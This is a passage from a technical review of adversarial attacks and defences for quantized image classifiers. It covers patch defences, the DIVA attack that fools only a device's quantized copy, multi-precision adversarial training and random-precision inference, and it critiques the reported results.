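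Patches may not always transfer better than changes to all pixels. Yang and colleagues' MIM examples from a 32-bit ResNet-34 fooled its 2-bit version 77% of the time, compared with 52% for LAVAN on the 2-bit ResNet-34. This is only a loose comparison, because Yang and colleagues trained their 2-bit network with rounding and used a large budget. Still, it suggests that the strength of the attack matters more than whether it is a patch.

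### Training on patches from several widths

The usual defence against patches is to add them to the training images, which the two papers call patch-based adversarial training (PBAT). PBAT protects poorly against patches made at another precision. An 8-bit network trained this way was fooled by 41% of 8×8 patches of a kind it had seen in training, but by 71% when the patches were made at 4 bits.

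*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* proposes a defence called QADT-R to close this gap. It has three components:

- **Patches made across widths.** The training program generates patches on the quantized network itself, and it rounds both the image and the patch to the chosen precision before combining them.
- **Training that changes the width.** At each step, the program draws one bit width for the weights and one for the activations from 32, 8, 5, 4 and 2 bits. The network therefore meets patches at every precision.
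- **Gradient perturbation.** In half the training steps, the program alters the gradient before using it to update the network.

Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the altered gradient is

g̃ = g + α · (β · g/‖g‖ + γ · ξ)

where g is the true gradient, ξ is random noise, and α, β and γ set the strengths. The β term points in the same direction as g and only lengthens it, so any change of direction comes from the noise. The researchers say that the perturbation makes it harder for an attacker to optimise a patch. But the noise exists only during training. An attacker with the finished network can compute its gradients as usual, so whatever protection this component gives has to come from its effect on the learned weights.

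The researchers' measurements suggest that this effect is small. On CIFAR-10 at full precision, attacks succeeded 24.8% of the time against the complete defence. The rate rose to 34.5% without the patches made across widths, 30.2% without the changes of width, and 27.6% without the gradient perturbation. The researchers nevertheless describe the perturbation as the component with the largest effect.

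### Penalizing agreement between widths

Guesmi and colleagues argue that patches transfer because a network forms similar internal features at every precision, and they designed TriQDef to make those features differ. Like QADT-R, it trains a single set of weights for 32, 8, 5, 4 and 2 bits. Its first component, the Feature Disalignment Penalty, adds a cost to the loss when two widths respond to a patched image in a similar way:

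L_FDP = Σ over layers and pairs of widths of [α · overlap(Eᵢ, Eⱼ) + β · cos(Hᵢ, Hⱼ)]

E is a map of the edges in a layer's output, and H is a histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which records edge directions in each small area. The overlap is 1 when the edges coincide. The penalty applies only to early and middle layers, so the last layers can still agree on the class. Guesmi and colleagues set α to 0.5 and β to 1.

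The second component, the Gradient Perceptual Dissonance Penalty, applies the same two measures to the gradients of the loss with respect to the input. The third is a schedule that begins with the higher precisions and adds the lower ones later, because starting with all of them makes training unstable. Half the images in each batch carry a patch, drawn from a collection made in advance on the full-precision network. The total loss is

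L = L_clean + L_patched + 0.8 · L_FDP + 0.5 · L_GPDP

Training takes about one and a half times as long as ordinary quantization-aware training. The finished network runs at its normal speed.

The case for the two penalties is weaker than Guesmi and colleagues suggest. In a ResNet on ImageNet, the edges at 5 and 4 bits overlapped by 79% to 100% depending on the layer, but the edges at full precision and 5 bits overlapped by only 20% to 37% in three of the four layers. But patches made at full precision still worked at low precision, so close agreement between features can't be necessary for transfer. These overlaps also fit Yang and colleagues' tests, where the versions at 5 bits and below behaved like one another and unlike the full-precision version.

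Guesmi and colleagues point out that the gradients at full precision and 2 bits had a cosine similarity of only 0.05 but a HOG similarity of 0.80. However, a histogram has no negative entries, so two unrelated images can also have a high HOG similarity, and the paper gives no figure for unrelated images. The HOG similarity was also between 0.80 and 0.82 for every pair of widths, including 5 and 4 bits, whose gradients had a much higher cosine similarity. It may therefore be a poor measure of what the gradients have in common.

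### How well the patch defences work

The table gives LAVAN's success rate on CIFAR-10. "New patches" have a size, position or precision not used in training. Double-Win Quant is a defence that trains and runs a network at randomly chosen precisions.

| Defence | 32 bits | 2 bits | 32 bits, new patches | 2 bits, new patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBAT | 51.4% | 39.7% | 77.2% | 65.3% |
| Double-Win Quant | 87.9% | 76.4% | 87.8% | 76.3% |
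| QADT-R | 28.5% | 19.3% | 30.1% | 21.0% |
| TriQDef | 32.4% | 26.2% | 35.6% | 27.3% |

Double-Win Quant did no better than a network with no defence, which is unsurprising because it was designed for small changes to all pixels. PBAT helped against familiar patches but lost about 26 points on new ones. The two newer defences lost at most about three points.

By these figures, the older defence, QADT-R, is better than TriQDef in every column, and on ImageNet too. Guesmi and colleagues do not include QADT-R in their comparison. TriQDef does keep slightly more clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 89.4% at full precision and 75.8% at 2 bits, compared with 87.9% and 75.1% for QADT-R.

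Several inconsistencies make the exact numbers doubtful. In the main results for QADT-R, attacks succeed less often as the number of bits falls, but in the tests of its components they succeed more often. The TriQDef paper reports attack success rates against PBAT on ImageNet of 53.4% at 32 bits and 37.1% at 2 bits, then lists the same numbers in another table as PBAT's robust accuracy, even though a better defense should lower the first measure and raise the second. The results for TriQDef without the feature penalty are identical for familiar and new patches at every width on both datasets, which looks like a copying error.

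A bigger problem is that neither paper reports an attack designed to beat its defence. QADT-R was tested only with standard patch attacks. Guesmi and colleagues also tested TriQDef with PatchAttack, which adapts its patch by querying the target and doesn't need gradients, but doesn't account for the penalties. At 32 bits on CIFAR-10, PatchAttack succeeded against TriQDef 43% of the time, compared with 32% for LAVAN. This could indicate gradient masking, though PatchAttack also beat LAVAN by a similar margin on PBAT.

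An attacker who knew about TriQDef could optimise the patch directly on the defended network, drawing a new bit width at each step. Guesmi and colleagues describe using nearly this procedure to generate training patches, but they don't report how well the finished network resists it. If the device runs at one known precision, such as 2 bits, the attack is simpler still. The patch doesn't need to transfer to other widths, so making the widths disagree offers no obvious protection. The low success rates in the table therefore show resistance to standard patches, but robustness against an informed attacker remains unknown.

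### Fooling only the quantized copy

Sometimes an attacker wants an image to fool a network at one precision but not at another. A company may run quantized copies of a network on thousands of kinds of phones and cameras, but keep the full-precision original on its servers to investigate errors. If an image fools a quantized copy but the original classifies it correctly, the company may not realise it was attacked.

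Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Models*, built an attack called DIVA for this purpose. Unlike the attack in *Qu-ANTI-zation* by Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), where someone tampers with the weights before release so that quantization triggers bad behaviour, DIVA changes only the input. It uses PGD to maximise

p_orig(x′)[y] − c · p_quant(x′)[y]

where the two terms are the probabilities that the original and the quantized copy assign to the correct class y. The first term keeps the original right and the second makes the copy wrong. A larger c puts more weight on fooling the copy, and Hao and colleagues used c = 1 by default.

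With scores defined as in the overshoot condition, the quantized copy's score is s(x′) + e(x′), where s is the original's score and e is the error from quantization. For DIVA to succeed, s must stay positive and e must be negative enough to make the sum negative. Ordinary PGD on the copy lowers the sum, and usually lowers s too.

Hao and colleagues tested the attack on 8-bit versions of ResNet-50, MobileNet and DenseNet-121. They used 3,000 ImageNet images that all the relevant networks classified correctly, a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps. The table gives the range over the three architectures:

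| Attack | Copy wrong | Copy wrong and original right |
|---|---|---|
| PGD on the copy | 98.4–98.7% | 30.2–50.9% |
| DIVA, with access to both networks | 95.1–97.0% | 92.3–97.0% |

Keeping the original model's prediction correct therefore lowered the attack's success rate on the copy by only a few points. In one example, the 8-bit ResNet-50 classified a picture of a pineapple as a pile of stones with 79% confidence, while the original still classified it as a pineapple with 76% confidence.

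PGD fooled the 8-bit ResNet-50 almost every time, but about 40% of the images failed to fool the original, a much larger loss than Costa and Pinto found with AutoAttack in the opposite direction. Rounding alone probably doesn't explain this, because Hao and colleagues trained each copy for two more epochs after adding the rounding, and they noticed that further epochs made the two networks disagree more without improving accuracy. On 6% to 8% of unaltered images, one network was right and the other wrong.

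An attacker is more likely to have the phone's copy than the original. Hao and colleagues therefore trained a full-precision stand-in to imitate the copy, using about 12,800 images that the original had not been trained on, and ran DIVA on the stand-in and the copy. The resulting images fooled the copy and left the original correct 71% to 96% of the time. When the attacker had neither network's weights and built stand-ins for both, the rate was 30% to 77%, still higher than PGD's.

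The attack also worked on a face recognition network for 150 people. Hao and colleagues computed the gradients on a simulation of the 8-bit network, because the device's software doesn't provide them, and then converted the network to real 8-bit integers for a phone-type processor. DIVA achieved both aims on 98% of the images. On ordinary photographs, the original network was 99.4% accurate and the 8-bit copy 99.0%, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal the weakness.

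Adversarial training made the attack much harder. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, PGD fooled the copy but not the original 10.5% of the time, compared with 12.8% for DIVA with c = 5. With c = 1.5, the best value Hao and colleagues found, DIVA's rate was 10.1% above PGD's, presumably in percentage points. They think that adversarial training leaves less space between the two networks' decision boundaries. If so, it would be harder to find an image that fools only one precision and easier to find one that fools both.

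## How is one network trained to be robust at several bit widths?

*Any-Precision Deep Neural Networks* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a single ResNet-50 that can run at 1, 2, 4, 8 or 32 bits. It takes up 104 MB, compared with 220 MB for five separately trained networks. Researchers developed multi-precision training to save storage and to let a device trade accuracy for speed. The robust versions add adversarial training to the same procedure, so they have the same difficulties.

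### Sharing one set of weights

During training, the program keeps one full-precision copy of the weights and rounds it to each width in turn. Afterwards, the developer can store the weights at 8 bits and get the lower widths by dropping the last bits. For example, the weight 10010100 becomes 1001 at 4 bits and 10 at 2 bits.

A network trained only at full precision becomes much less accurate at low bit widths. When Yu and colleagues dropped bits from an ordinary ResNet-50, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.95% to 42.70% at 4 bits and to 0.14% at 2 bits. Their own network reached 74.75% at 4 bits and 73.24% at 2 bits because each training step summed the losses at all five bit widths before updating the weights once.

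The training widths should include the lowest one the device will use. A ResNet-20 trained at 2 and 8 bits had 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when run at 1 bit, which is no better than guessing. One trained at 1 and 8 bits had 90% accuracy at 2 bits, which was not one of its training widths.

### Why each width needs its own normalization

Batch normalization rescales every channel of a layer's output:

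x̂ = γ · (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε₀) + β

μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, γ and β are learned, and ε₀ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, μ and σ² come from the current batch of images. At inference, the network uses running averages collected over many batches, and these cause trouble when the width varies.

Suppose a channel has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 at 8 bits, but a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3 at 1 bit. If both bit widths share the same running averages, the stored mean is 4 and the stored variance is 5. At 8 bits, the normalized values then have a mean of −0.89 instead of 0. If the next step is a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and the values are normally distributed, only about 2% of them stay positive, compared with half during training.

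*Switchable Precision Neural Networks* (Guerra, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes this failure, in which the network trains properly but predicts inaccurately at test time. When Yu and colleagues used a single set of statistics, training did not converge at all.

Both groups used switchable batch normalization, which keeps a separate mean μ and variance σ², and usually a separate γ and β, for each width. *Slimmable Neural Networks* introduced the technique for networks with an adjustable number of channels. It adds only 0.4 MB per width to the ResNet-50 of Yu and colleagues. According to Guerra and colleagues, the separate μ and σ² are essential, while the separate γ and β only improve accuracy. However, γ and β may matter more to an attacker, because they let the same weights compute a different function at each width.

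### How widths interfere during training

Even with separate statistics, one set of weights has to suit every width. A recent attempt to reduce the conflict comes from Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Double Rounding*. Their method rounds each weight W to the highest width h, and then rounds the result again to get a lower width l:

W_h = round(W / s)

W_l = round(W_h / 2^(h−l))

where s is the gap between levels at the highest width, which the network learns. (Both results are also clipped to the available range.) Take a weight stored as 93 at 8 bits. At 4 bits, 93/16 = 5.8 rounds to 6, which stands for 96 on the original scale. Simply dropping the last four bits would give 5, which stands for 80. The second rounding therefore preserves the weight more accurately, and the device needs to store only the 8-bit integers.

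Huang and colleagues found that the highest and lowest widths still competed. The best gap between levels differs from one width to another, and the gradients that adjust it differ in size, so some widths learn faster than others. Their remedy, AdaScale, gives each width b its own learning rate for these gaps:

λ_b = λ · (1 − g_b)

λ is the base rate and g_b is the average size of the gradient over the layers, with each layer's value capped at 1. If g_b is 0.3, the gaps change at 70% of the base rate. An earlier version of the paper, *Nearly Lossless Adaptive Bit Switching* (2025), subtracted the gradient term from λ and multiplied the result by a fixed factor of 1 at 8 bits, 0.1 at 6 bits and 0.01 at 4 bits. As written, that formula gives a negative rate whenever the gradient term exceeds λ, which the newer one avoids.

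AdaScale raised 2-bit accuracy on ImageNet from 70.3% to 72.3% for ResNet-50 and from 45.0% to 50.4% for MobileNetV2, a compact network. Accuracy at the higher widths rose by up to 1.1 points. But the widths still interfered with one another. Adding a 2-bit setting to a MobileNetV2 that ran at 4, 6 and 8 bits lowered its accuracy at each of those widths by more than a point.

Bit widths can share one set of weights more easily in larger networks and on easier tasks. On CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues' shared ResNet-20 was slightly more accurate than separately trained networks at four of the five widths, and 0.1 points less accurate at 32 bits. This is partly due to distillation, which uses the outputs at a higher width as training targets for a lower one.

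### Adding an attack to each training step

*Double-Win Quant* (2021) combined adversarial training with a random choice of precision, both in training and at inference. Fu and colleagues then developed the idea alongside a chip designed for it, under the name Random Precision Switch. For each batch of images x with labels y, training goes as follows:

1. Draw a bit width q at random from the list of widths.
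2. Round the shared weights and the activations to q bits, and switch to the batch normalization parameters for q.
3. Starting from a small or zero change δ, take seven PGD steps on this q-bit network.
4. Compute the loss of the same q-bit network on x + δ.
5. Use its gradient to update the shared full-precision weights and the normalization parameters for q, and leave the other widths' normalization parameters alone.

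The next batch gets a new draw. After training, the device can round the weights to any width on the list and load the matching normalization parameters.

In effect, the procedure solves

minimise over w: average over q of Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_q(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

Here w denotes the shared weights and f_q the network run at q bits. Because the maximum is inside the average, the simulated attacker knows the current width and has to fool the network only at that width. The network therefore never trains on images designed to fool several widths at once. Putting the average inside the maximum, so that one δ has to raise the average loss over all widths, would train the network on such images, but each attack step would then need gradients from several widths or a random sample of them.

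### One width per step or all of them

Drawing one width keeps the cost down. As *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness* (2024) points out, seven-step adversarial training needs seven backward passes to make the attack and one more to update the weights. With K widths, the backward passes per batch come to:

| Training method | K widths | Five widths |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, losses summed over all widths | K | 5 |
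| Attack at one randomly drawn width | 8 | 8 |
| One shared attack, losses summed over all widths | 7 + K | 12 |
| Separate attack at each width, losses summed | 8K | 40 |

Training at one randomly drawn width per batch has the same objective as summing the losses over all widths with a separate attack at each, because the gradient at the drawn width equals, on average, the summed gradient divided by K, the number of widths. Drawing one width gives a noisier gradient, and with five widths each set of normalization parameters is trained on only a fifth of the batches. But it allows five updates for the same computation as one update on the summed loss.

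If all bit widths share adversarial images crafted at 32 bits, the 4-bit version trains on transferred examples, which are usually weaker than a white-box attack on that version. Its loss on these examples could be low even though an attacker with access to the 4-bit version can easily fool it.

In their training without attacks, Huang and colleagues run every width on each batch and update the weights after each width. They found this more accurate than a single summed update when they combined it with AdaScale. It is unclear whether this also holds for adversarial training, because the attacks make each width's gradient noisier.

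All of these methods also minimise the average loss across bit widths, which can be low even when the network is not very robust at one of them. A company that runs the network permanently at 2 bits gets no benefit from high robust accuracy at 8 bits. It would do better to minimise the loss at whichever width has the highest loss, or to train only at 2 bits.

### Two aims that can conflict

Let A(p, q) be the robust accuracy at width q under an attack crafted at width p. A defender may want two things:

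- **Robustness at every width:** A(q, q) should be high for each q.
- **Low transfer between widths:** A(p, q) should be well above A(q, q) whenever p and q differ.

The aims conflict because the gap between accuracy under transferred and white-box attacks is limited by the difference between clean and white-box accuracy. For the adversarially trained network of Fu and colleagues, that limit was about 31 points. Raising its white-box accuracy from 51% to 60%, with clean accuracy unchanged, would lower the limit to 22. A large gap is therefore not in itself a good sign, because a defender can produce one by making the network weaker against white-box attacks.

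There can also be a real conflict over what the network learns. Suppose an image has two inputs, which are 1.0 and 0.6 for one class and −1.0 and −0.6 for the other. Each input has its own channel, and the class is the sign of the channels' sum. All widths share weights, but switchable batch normalization gives each width its own multiplier γ for each channel.

If two widths both ignore the second input, each withstands any change smaller than 1.0, and every attack that fools one transfers to the other. If instead one width uses only the first input and the other uses only the second, a gradient-based attack on either width changes only the input that the other ignores, so it doesn't transfer. However, the width that uses the second input now withstands only changes smaller than 0.6. An attacker with a budget of 0.8 can fool that width, but could fool neither width before.

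With a budget of 1.1, the separate design looks better because an attack on one width leaves the other correct, although changing both inputs at once would still fool both. If the second input had also been 1.0, separating the widths would have had no drawback. The aims conflict only when the network has too few equally reliable features to give each width its own.

Switchable batch normalization therefore has two uses. Yu and colleagues needed it for training to converge, while Fu and colleagues also use it to make the network's versions at different bit widths differ more, so that attacks transfer less between them. Guerra and colleagues use distillation, training the low-precision versions to match the outputs and internal features of the full-precision one. This should make the versions more accurate but also more alike, which probably makes attacks transfer more easily.

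Some similarity between bit widths is unavoidable if they share weights. Yu and colleagues compared the gradients that different widths produced for the shared weights and found cosine similarities between 0.9 and 1. They consider such similarity necessary for joint training. This doesn't prove that attacks transfer between widths, because an attack follows the gradient with respect to the image, and two widths could have similar weight gradients but different image gradients.

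Yu and colleagues suggest that the small remaining disagreement makes their network harder to attack. They report that its full-precision version was over 10% more accurate under FGSM than a separately trained network, but a test with FGSM alone is weak evidence.

Of the two patch defences, QADT-R, from *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, is designed to produce features that stay the same at every precision, whereas TriQDef penalizes such features. QADT-R's lower attack success rates suggest that features don't need to differ between widths for a network to resist standard patches.

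### Robustness and accuracy at each width

Few methods since 2021 train one set of weights to be robust at several bit widths. QADT-R and TriQDef do, but against adversarial patches rather than small changes to all pixels. Ordinary multi-precision training has advanced further in that time, although Huang and colleagues, for instance, evaluate their networks only on clean data. Much of the evidence on individual widths therefore comes from networks made robust at one precision at a time.

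Fu and colleagues observe that an adversarially trained network is less robust at lower bit widths when the attacker crafts examples at the width the network is using. Gupta and Ajanthan similarly found that their adversarially trained binary networks were less robust than the full-precision one. A device that switches to a low width to save energy may therefore become easier to fool, even if attacks crafted at other widths transfer poorly.

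Rounding an adversarially trained network afterwards can ruin it altogether. Song, Ranjan and Li (2021), in *A Layer-wise Adversarial-aware Quantization Optimization for Improving Robustness*, rounded the weights of such a network to 3 bits, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 87.3% to 19.8%. An ordinary network lost less. They write the change in a layer's output as

W·Δx + ΔW·x + ΔW·Δx

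where Δx is the attacker's change to the layer's input and ΔW is the rounding error in the weights. Adversarial training teaches the network to tolerate the first term, but does nothing to reduce the second, which is there even without an attack.

Giving extra bits to selected layers brought clean accuracy back to 83.7%. Accuracy under PGD also rose, from 19.2% to 83.3%. The attacker in this test knew the network's architecture but not its weights, and the same kind of attack lowered the full-precision network's accuracy by only about one point, so the recovery is much stronger evidence of restored accuracy than of robustness.

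Training with rounding avoids this collapse, but the result depends on the starting weights. In *Investigating the Impact of Quantization on Adversarial Robustness*, a network adversarially trained at 4 bits was 12 points less accurate than a robust full-precision network if it started from weights with only ordinary training. Starting from adversarially trained weights preserved their robustness. A developer who wants several widths would therefore probably do well to make the network robust at high precision first and add the low widths later, much as TriQDef does for patches.

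The benefit of robust training also depends on the width. *ODG-Q* (2022), a method that trains quantized networks on varied adversarial examples, improved robustness at every width from 32 bits to 1 bit. The improvement grew as the width fell to 4 bits, then shrank at lower widths. The paper attributes the decline to the limited capacity of very low-precision networks. This limit could be more severe in a shared network, where the same weights must work at 1 or 2 bits and at higher widths.

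For the cost in clean accuracy, Guesmi and colleagues offer one of the few direct comparisons on a shared network. The table sets TriQDef against ordinary quantization-aware training:

| Dataset | Training | 32 bits | 5 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 89.4% | 85.1% | 80.5% | 78.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | TriQDef | 89.4% | 83.3% | 78.2% | 75.8% |
| ImageNet | Ordinary | 85.2% | 79.3% | 77.5% | 73.9% |
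| ImageNet | TriQDef | 85.2% | 78.1% | 75.1% | 72.5% |

The defence doesn't reduce accuracy at full precision but reduces it by 1.2 to 2.4 points at the lower widths, although Guesmi and colleagues elsewhere put the loss at under 1%. The baselines are also odd. With ordinary training, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell nine points between 32 and 4 bits, while the shared ResNet-20 of Yu and colleagues lost almost nothing. The 85.2% on ImageNet comes from a ResNet-34, yet it is nine points above the full-precision accuracy that Huang and colleagues report for the larger ResNet-50. The accuracy loss from the defence could be quite different when measured against a stronger baseline.

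## How much does choosing the precision at random add in its authors' tests?

Fu and colleagues report that choosing the bit width at random raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 51.17% to 65.15% under 20-step PGD. The gain was about half as large under AutoAttack. Both figures are for an attacker who chooses one precision before crafting the image.

### How the random draw works

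Random precision inference runs the shared network from the previous section at a bit width drawn at random from a list, by default the 13 widths from 4 to 16 bits. The separate normalization parameters need no extra hardware because the device can fold them into the quantizer's scale factors and the layer's bias.

The attacker in these tests has the weights and the list of precisions but doesn't know which precision the device will pick. The attacker picks a precision p at random from the same list and crafts the image on the p-bit version of the network. Fu and colleagues give two reasons why this attacker is strong enough. A precision that isn't on the list can never match the device's, so using one should only help the defender. And if the attacker favours the precisions that make the best attacks, the defender can respond by using the most resistant ones more often.

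Let A(p, q) again be the accuracy at width q under an attack crafted at width p. If both sides draw independently and with equal chances from K widths, every cell of the transfer matrix is equally likely:

expected accuracy = (1/K²) · Σ_p Σ_q A(p, q)

The matrix has K cells on the diagonal, with mean D, and K(K − 1) other cells, with mean T. Their sums are K·D and K(K − 1)·T, so

expected accuracy = (1/K) · D + (1 − 1/K) · T

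For 2, 3, 4 and 32 bits, the CIFAR-10 matrix of Bernhard and colleagues has D = 7.5% and T = 32.6%, so the formula with K = 4 gives 26.3%.

With 13 widths, attacker and defender draw the same one only 7.7% of the time. If D, the accuracy when the widths match, is 51%, roughly that of the full-precision baseline, then T, the accuracy when they differ, has to be 66.3% to produce the reported 65.15%. If D is only 40%, T barely changes, to 67.2%. The reported accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on how poorly attacks transfer between widths, and very little on how well the network withstands an attack made at the width it is using.

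The formula also helps judge the two reasons for this threat model. Letting the attacker choose the best single precision may not matter much, since in the matrix of Bernhard and colleagues, always attacking at 2 bits leaves the defender with 24% accuracy, compared with 26.3% when the attacker chooses at random. A defender who responds by favouring a few widths also makes it more common for the attack and the defence to use the same precision.

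The argument about precisions outside the list is weaker. With D = 51% and T = 66.3%, the chance of a match lowers the defender's accuracy by only 1.2 points. An attack from an unlisted precision would do more damage overall if better transfer lowered accuracy by more than that. This could realistically happen, because attacks made on the 2-bit networks of Yang and colleagues often transferred better than attacks made on their 32-bit ones.

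A more important limit is that the attacker in these tests targets only one precision. The tests show that an image crafted at one precision often fails when the device randomly picks another. They don't cover an attacker who searches for one change to the image that works at many precisions.

### Results on CIFAR and ImageNet

In the table, the figure before each arrow is for a full-precision network with ordinary adversarial training, and the figure after it is for a network that uses random precision in training and inference. The attack on the CIFAR datasets is 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255, and the attack on ImageNet is 10-step PGD with a budget of 4/255. The last column is clean accuracy minus accuracy under attack.

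| Dataset | Network | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Points lost to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet-18 | 7-step PGD | 82.02% → 82.16% | 51.17% → 65.15% | 30.9 → 17.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-32 | 7-step PGD | 85.25% → 81.52% | 54.61% → 66.75% | 30.6 → 14.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet-18 | 7-step PGD | 56.31% → 56.20% | 27.97% → 41.74% | 28.3 → 14.5 |
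| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-32 | 7-step PGD | 60.36% → 58.41% | 31.06% → 40.45% | 29.3 → 18.0 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | FGSM with a random start | 55.45% → 63.21% | 30.28% → 37.93% | 25.2 → 25.3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | "Free" | 60.21% → 64.58% | 32.77% → 42.88% | 27.4 → 21.7 |

"Free" training saves computation by using each backward pass to update both the attack and the weights.

On the CIFAR datasets, random precision roughly halved the damage from PGD in three of the four comparisons. PreActResNet-18 kept its clean accuracy, while WideResNet-32 lost almost four points on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100.

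The ImageNet results are harder to interpret because clean accuracy rose too. With FGSM training, it rose by 7.8 points and accuracy under attack by 7.7, so PGD lowered accuracy by almost exactly as much as before. The network had become a better classifier, possibly because the new training procedure suited it better. With Free training, the drop in accuracy under PGD shrank by only about a fifth.

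A similar problem affects the largest gain that Fu and colleagues report at this budget. For a PreActResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM, random precision raised accuracy under PGD by 22.6 points, from 41.48% to 64.08%. But clean accuracy also rose by 13.5 points, from an unusually low 67.04%. For a WideResNet-32 trained the same way, random precision added only 9.9 points under PGD.

All the baselines run at full precision, so these comparisons combine the effects of rounding, training at random precisions and drawing the precision at random during inference. The random draw contributes the difference between the randomized network and the same network held at one known width. That difference could exceed 14 points at low widths, where white-box attacks do more damage to an adversarially trained network than at full precision.

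The gain grew with the perturbation budget. On PreActResNet-18, it was 14.0 points at 8/255, 18.9 at 12/255 and 23.3 at 16/255. The attack also did more damage to the baseline at larger budgets, and the gain stayed close to a constant share of that damage, at 45%, 48% and 48%. One would expect this if about half of the successful attacks fail at another width, whatever the budget. Fu and colleagues instead take the growing gain as a sign that the method suits more challenging conditions.

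Fu and colleagues also compare their random-precision network with one trained using Defensive Quantization, the penalty of Lin and colleagues. Under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10, the random-precision network was 14.6 points more accurate at 8/255 and 22.5 points at 16/255. The comparison favours random precision, because the attacker knew the precision of the Defensive Quantization network but had a one in 13 chance of guessing that of the random-precision network.

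### Why the gain is smaller under AutoAttack

The choice of attack changes the result more than the choice of network does. These are the CIFAR-10 accuracies of the networks with PGD training:

| Attack | Budget | PreActResNet-18 | Gain | WideResNet-32 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-step PGD | 8/255 | 51.17% → 65.15% | 14.0 | 54.61% → 66.75% | 12.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ∞ form | 8/255 | 57.88% → 71.44% | 13.6 | 62.13% → 72.10% | 10.0 |
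| AutoAttack | 8/255 | 47.18% → 54.56% | 7.4 | 51.66% → 58.54% | 6.9 |
| 20-step PGD | 12/255 | 37.84% → 56.73% | 18.9 | 39.73% → 53.74% | 14.0 |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ∞ form | 12/255 | 46.70% → 65.57% | 18.9 | 50.14% → 66.99% | 16.9 |
| AutoAttack | 12/255 | 27.59% → 35.83% | 8.2 | 30.71% → 39.83% | 9.1 |

The Carlini-Wagner results deserve the least weight. Even without random precision, the attack left PreActResNet-18 with 58% accuracy at 8/255, 11 points more than AutoAttack did, so it missed many adversarial examples.

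Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines two improved versions of PGD, the FAB attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the gradient-free Square Attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

At 8/255, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the PreActResNet-18 baseline's accuracy by 4.0 points and the randomized network's by 10.6, so the gain from randomization shrank by 6.6 points. Running PGD for 100 steps instead of 20 lowered the randomized network's accuracy by only 0.3 points. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose slightly with the extra steps, from 41.74% to 42.10%, which could be chance.

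One likely reason is that AutoAttack's versions of PGD overshoot the decision boundary by more, which helps an attack carry over to another width. Ordinary PGD has a fixed step size, and Croce and Hein found that its loss stops rising after a few steps. Their version starts with large steps, halves the step size when progress slows, and restarts from the best point found so far. For one of the two versions, they also replaced the usual loss. In its basic form, the new one is

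−(Z_y − max over i ≠ y of Z_i) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves this loss unchanged, so large scores can't flatten it as they did in the binary networks of Gupta and Ajanthan. After the label has flipped, the loss keeps pushing the correct class's score down relative to the others, which increases the overshoot.

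These changes also matter on ordinary networks. Across the non-random networks that Croce and Hein tested with ℓ∞ budgets, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best ordinary PGD attack and 48.53% under their version with the new loss.

Another possible reason is that AutoAttack gives the attacker several tries. If an image fools the network at 3 of the 13 widths, an attack with one random draw succeeds 23% of the time. If the test draws a new width for each of four tries and counts any success, the rate rises to 65%, although the image still fools the network at only 3 widths. Under this explanation, part of the lost gain comes from repeated draws, not stronger perturbations. An attacker can have this advantage in practice if the device accepts the same image repeatedly and draws a new width each time. Reporting the accuracy after each of the four attacks, with one fixed draw per image,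 would separate the two explanations.

Random draws also make AutoAttack's results unreliable. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AutoAttackFix* that AutoAttack decides whether an image is adversarial from a single run of the network. An image can pass that check only because of the width drawn for that run, and AutoAttack then stops working on it. If the final test draws a new width, the network may classify the image correctly, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. If the test keeps the first result instead, the defence looks weaker than it is.

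Fu and colleagues call AutoAttack one of the strongest adaptive attacks. It adapts its step size as it runs, but its standard version isn't designed for a network that changes from one run to the next. Croce and Hein, who developed it, propose it as a minimal test for new defences. The 7-point gain is therefore better evidence than the 14-point one, but AutoAttack may still miss images that would fool the network at most of its widths.

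### Which widths to include

Fu and colleagues tested five ranges of precision, 4–8, 4–12, 4–16, 8–12 and 8–16 bits, and random precision beat ordinary adversarial training in every range. They recommend a wide range because the network's precision is then less likely to match the attacker's.

It is surprising that the ranges starting at 8 bits work at all. If a value's full range is 1, rounding it to 4 bits and to 5 bits can give results that differ by up to 0.05. For 12 and 16 bits, the largest difference is about 0.0001. If only the rounding changed, attacks should transfer almost perfectly between 12 and 16 bits.

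The separate normalization parameters are a more plausible source of the protection at high widths than rounding. Fu and colleagues found that their random-precision training widened the gap between matched and unmatched attacks, especially at the higher widths, where rounding changes the network least. The 13 versions may therefore act as a randomized ensemble of slightly different networks, in which the bit width mainly selects the normalization parameters. This could be tested by keeping the rounding fixed at 8 bits and switching only those parameters. If the gain remained, the defence wouldn't need hardware that can change precision.

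### Trading robustness for energy

A device can narrow the range of precisions while running, without retraining the network. Fu and colleagues suggest using the full range when attacks are likely, a lower range when the battery is running down, and a fixed 4 bits when the surroundings are safe. On WideResNet-32, clean accuracy stayed between 81.5% and 84.7% across the four settings they tried.

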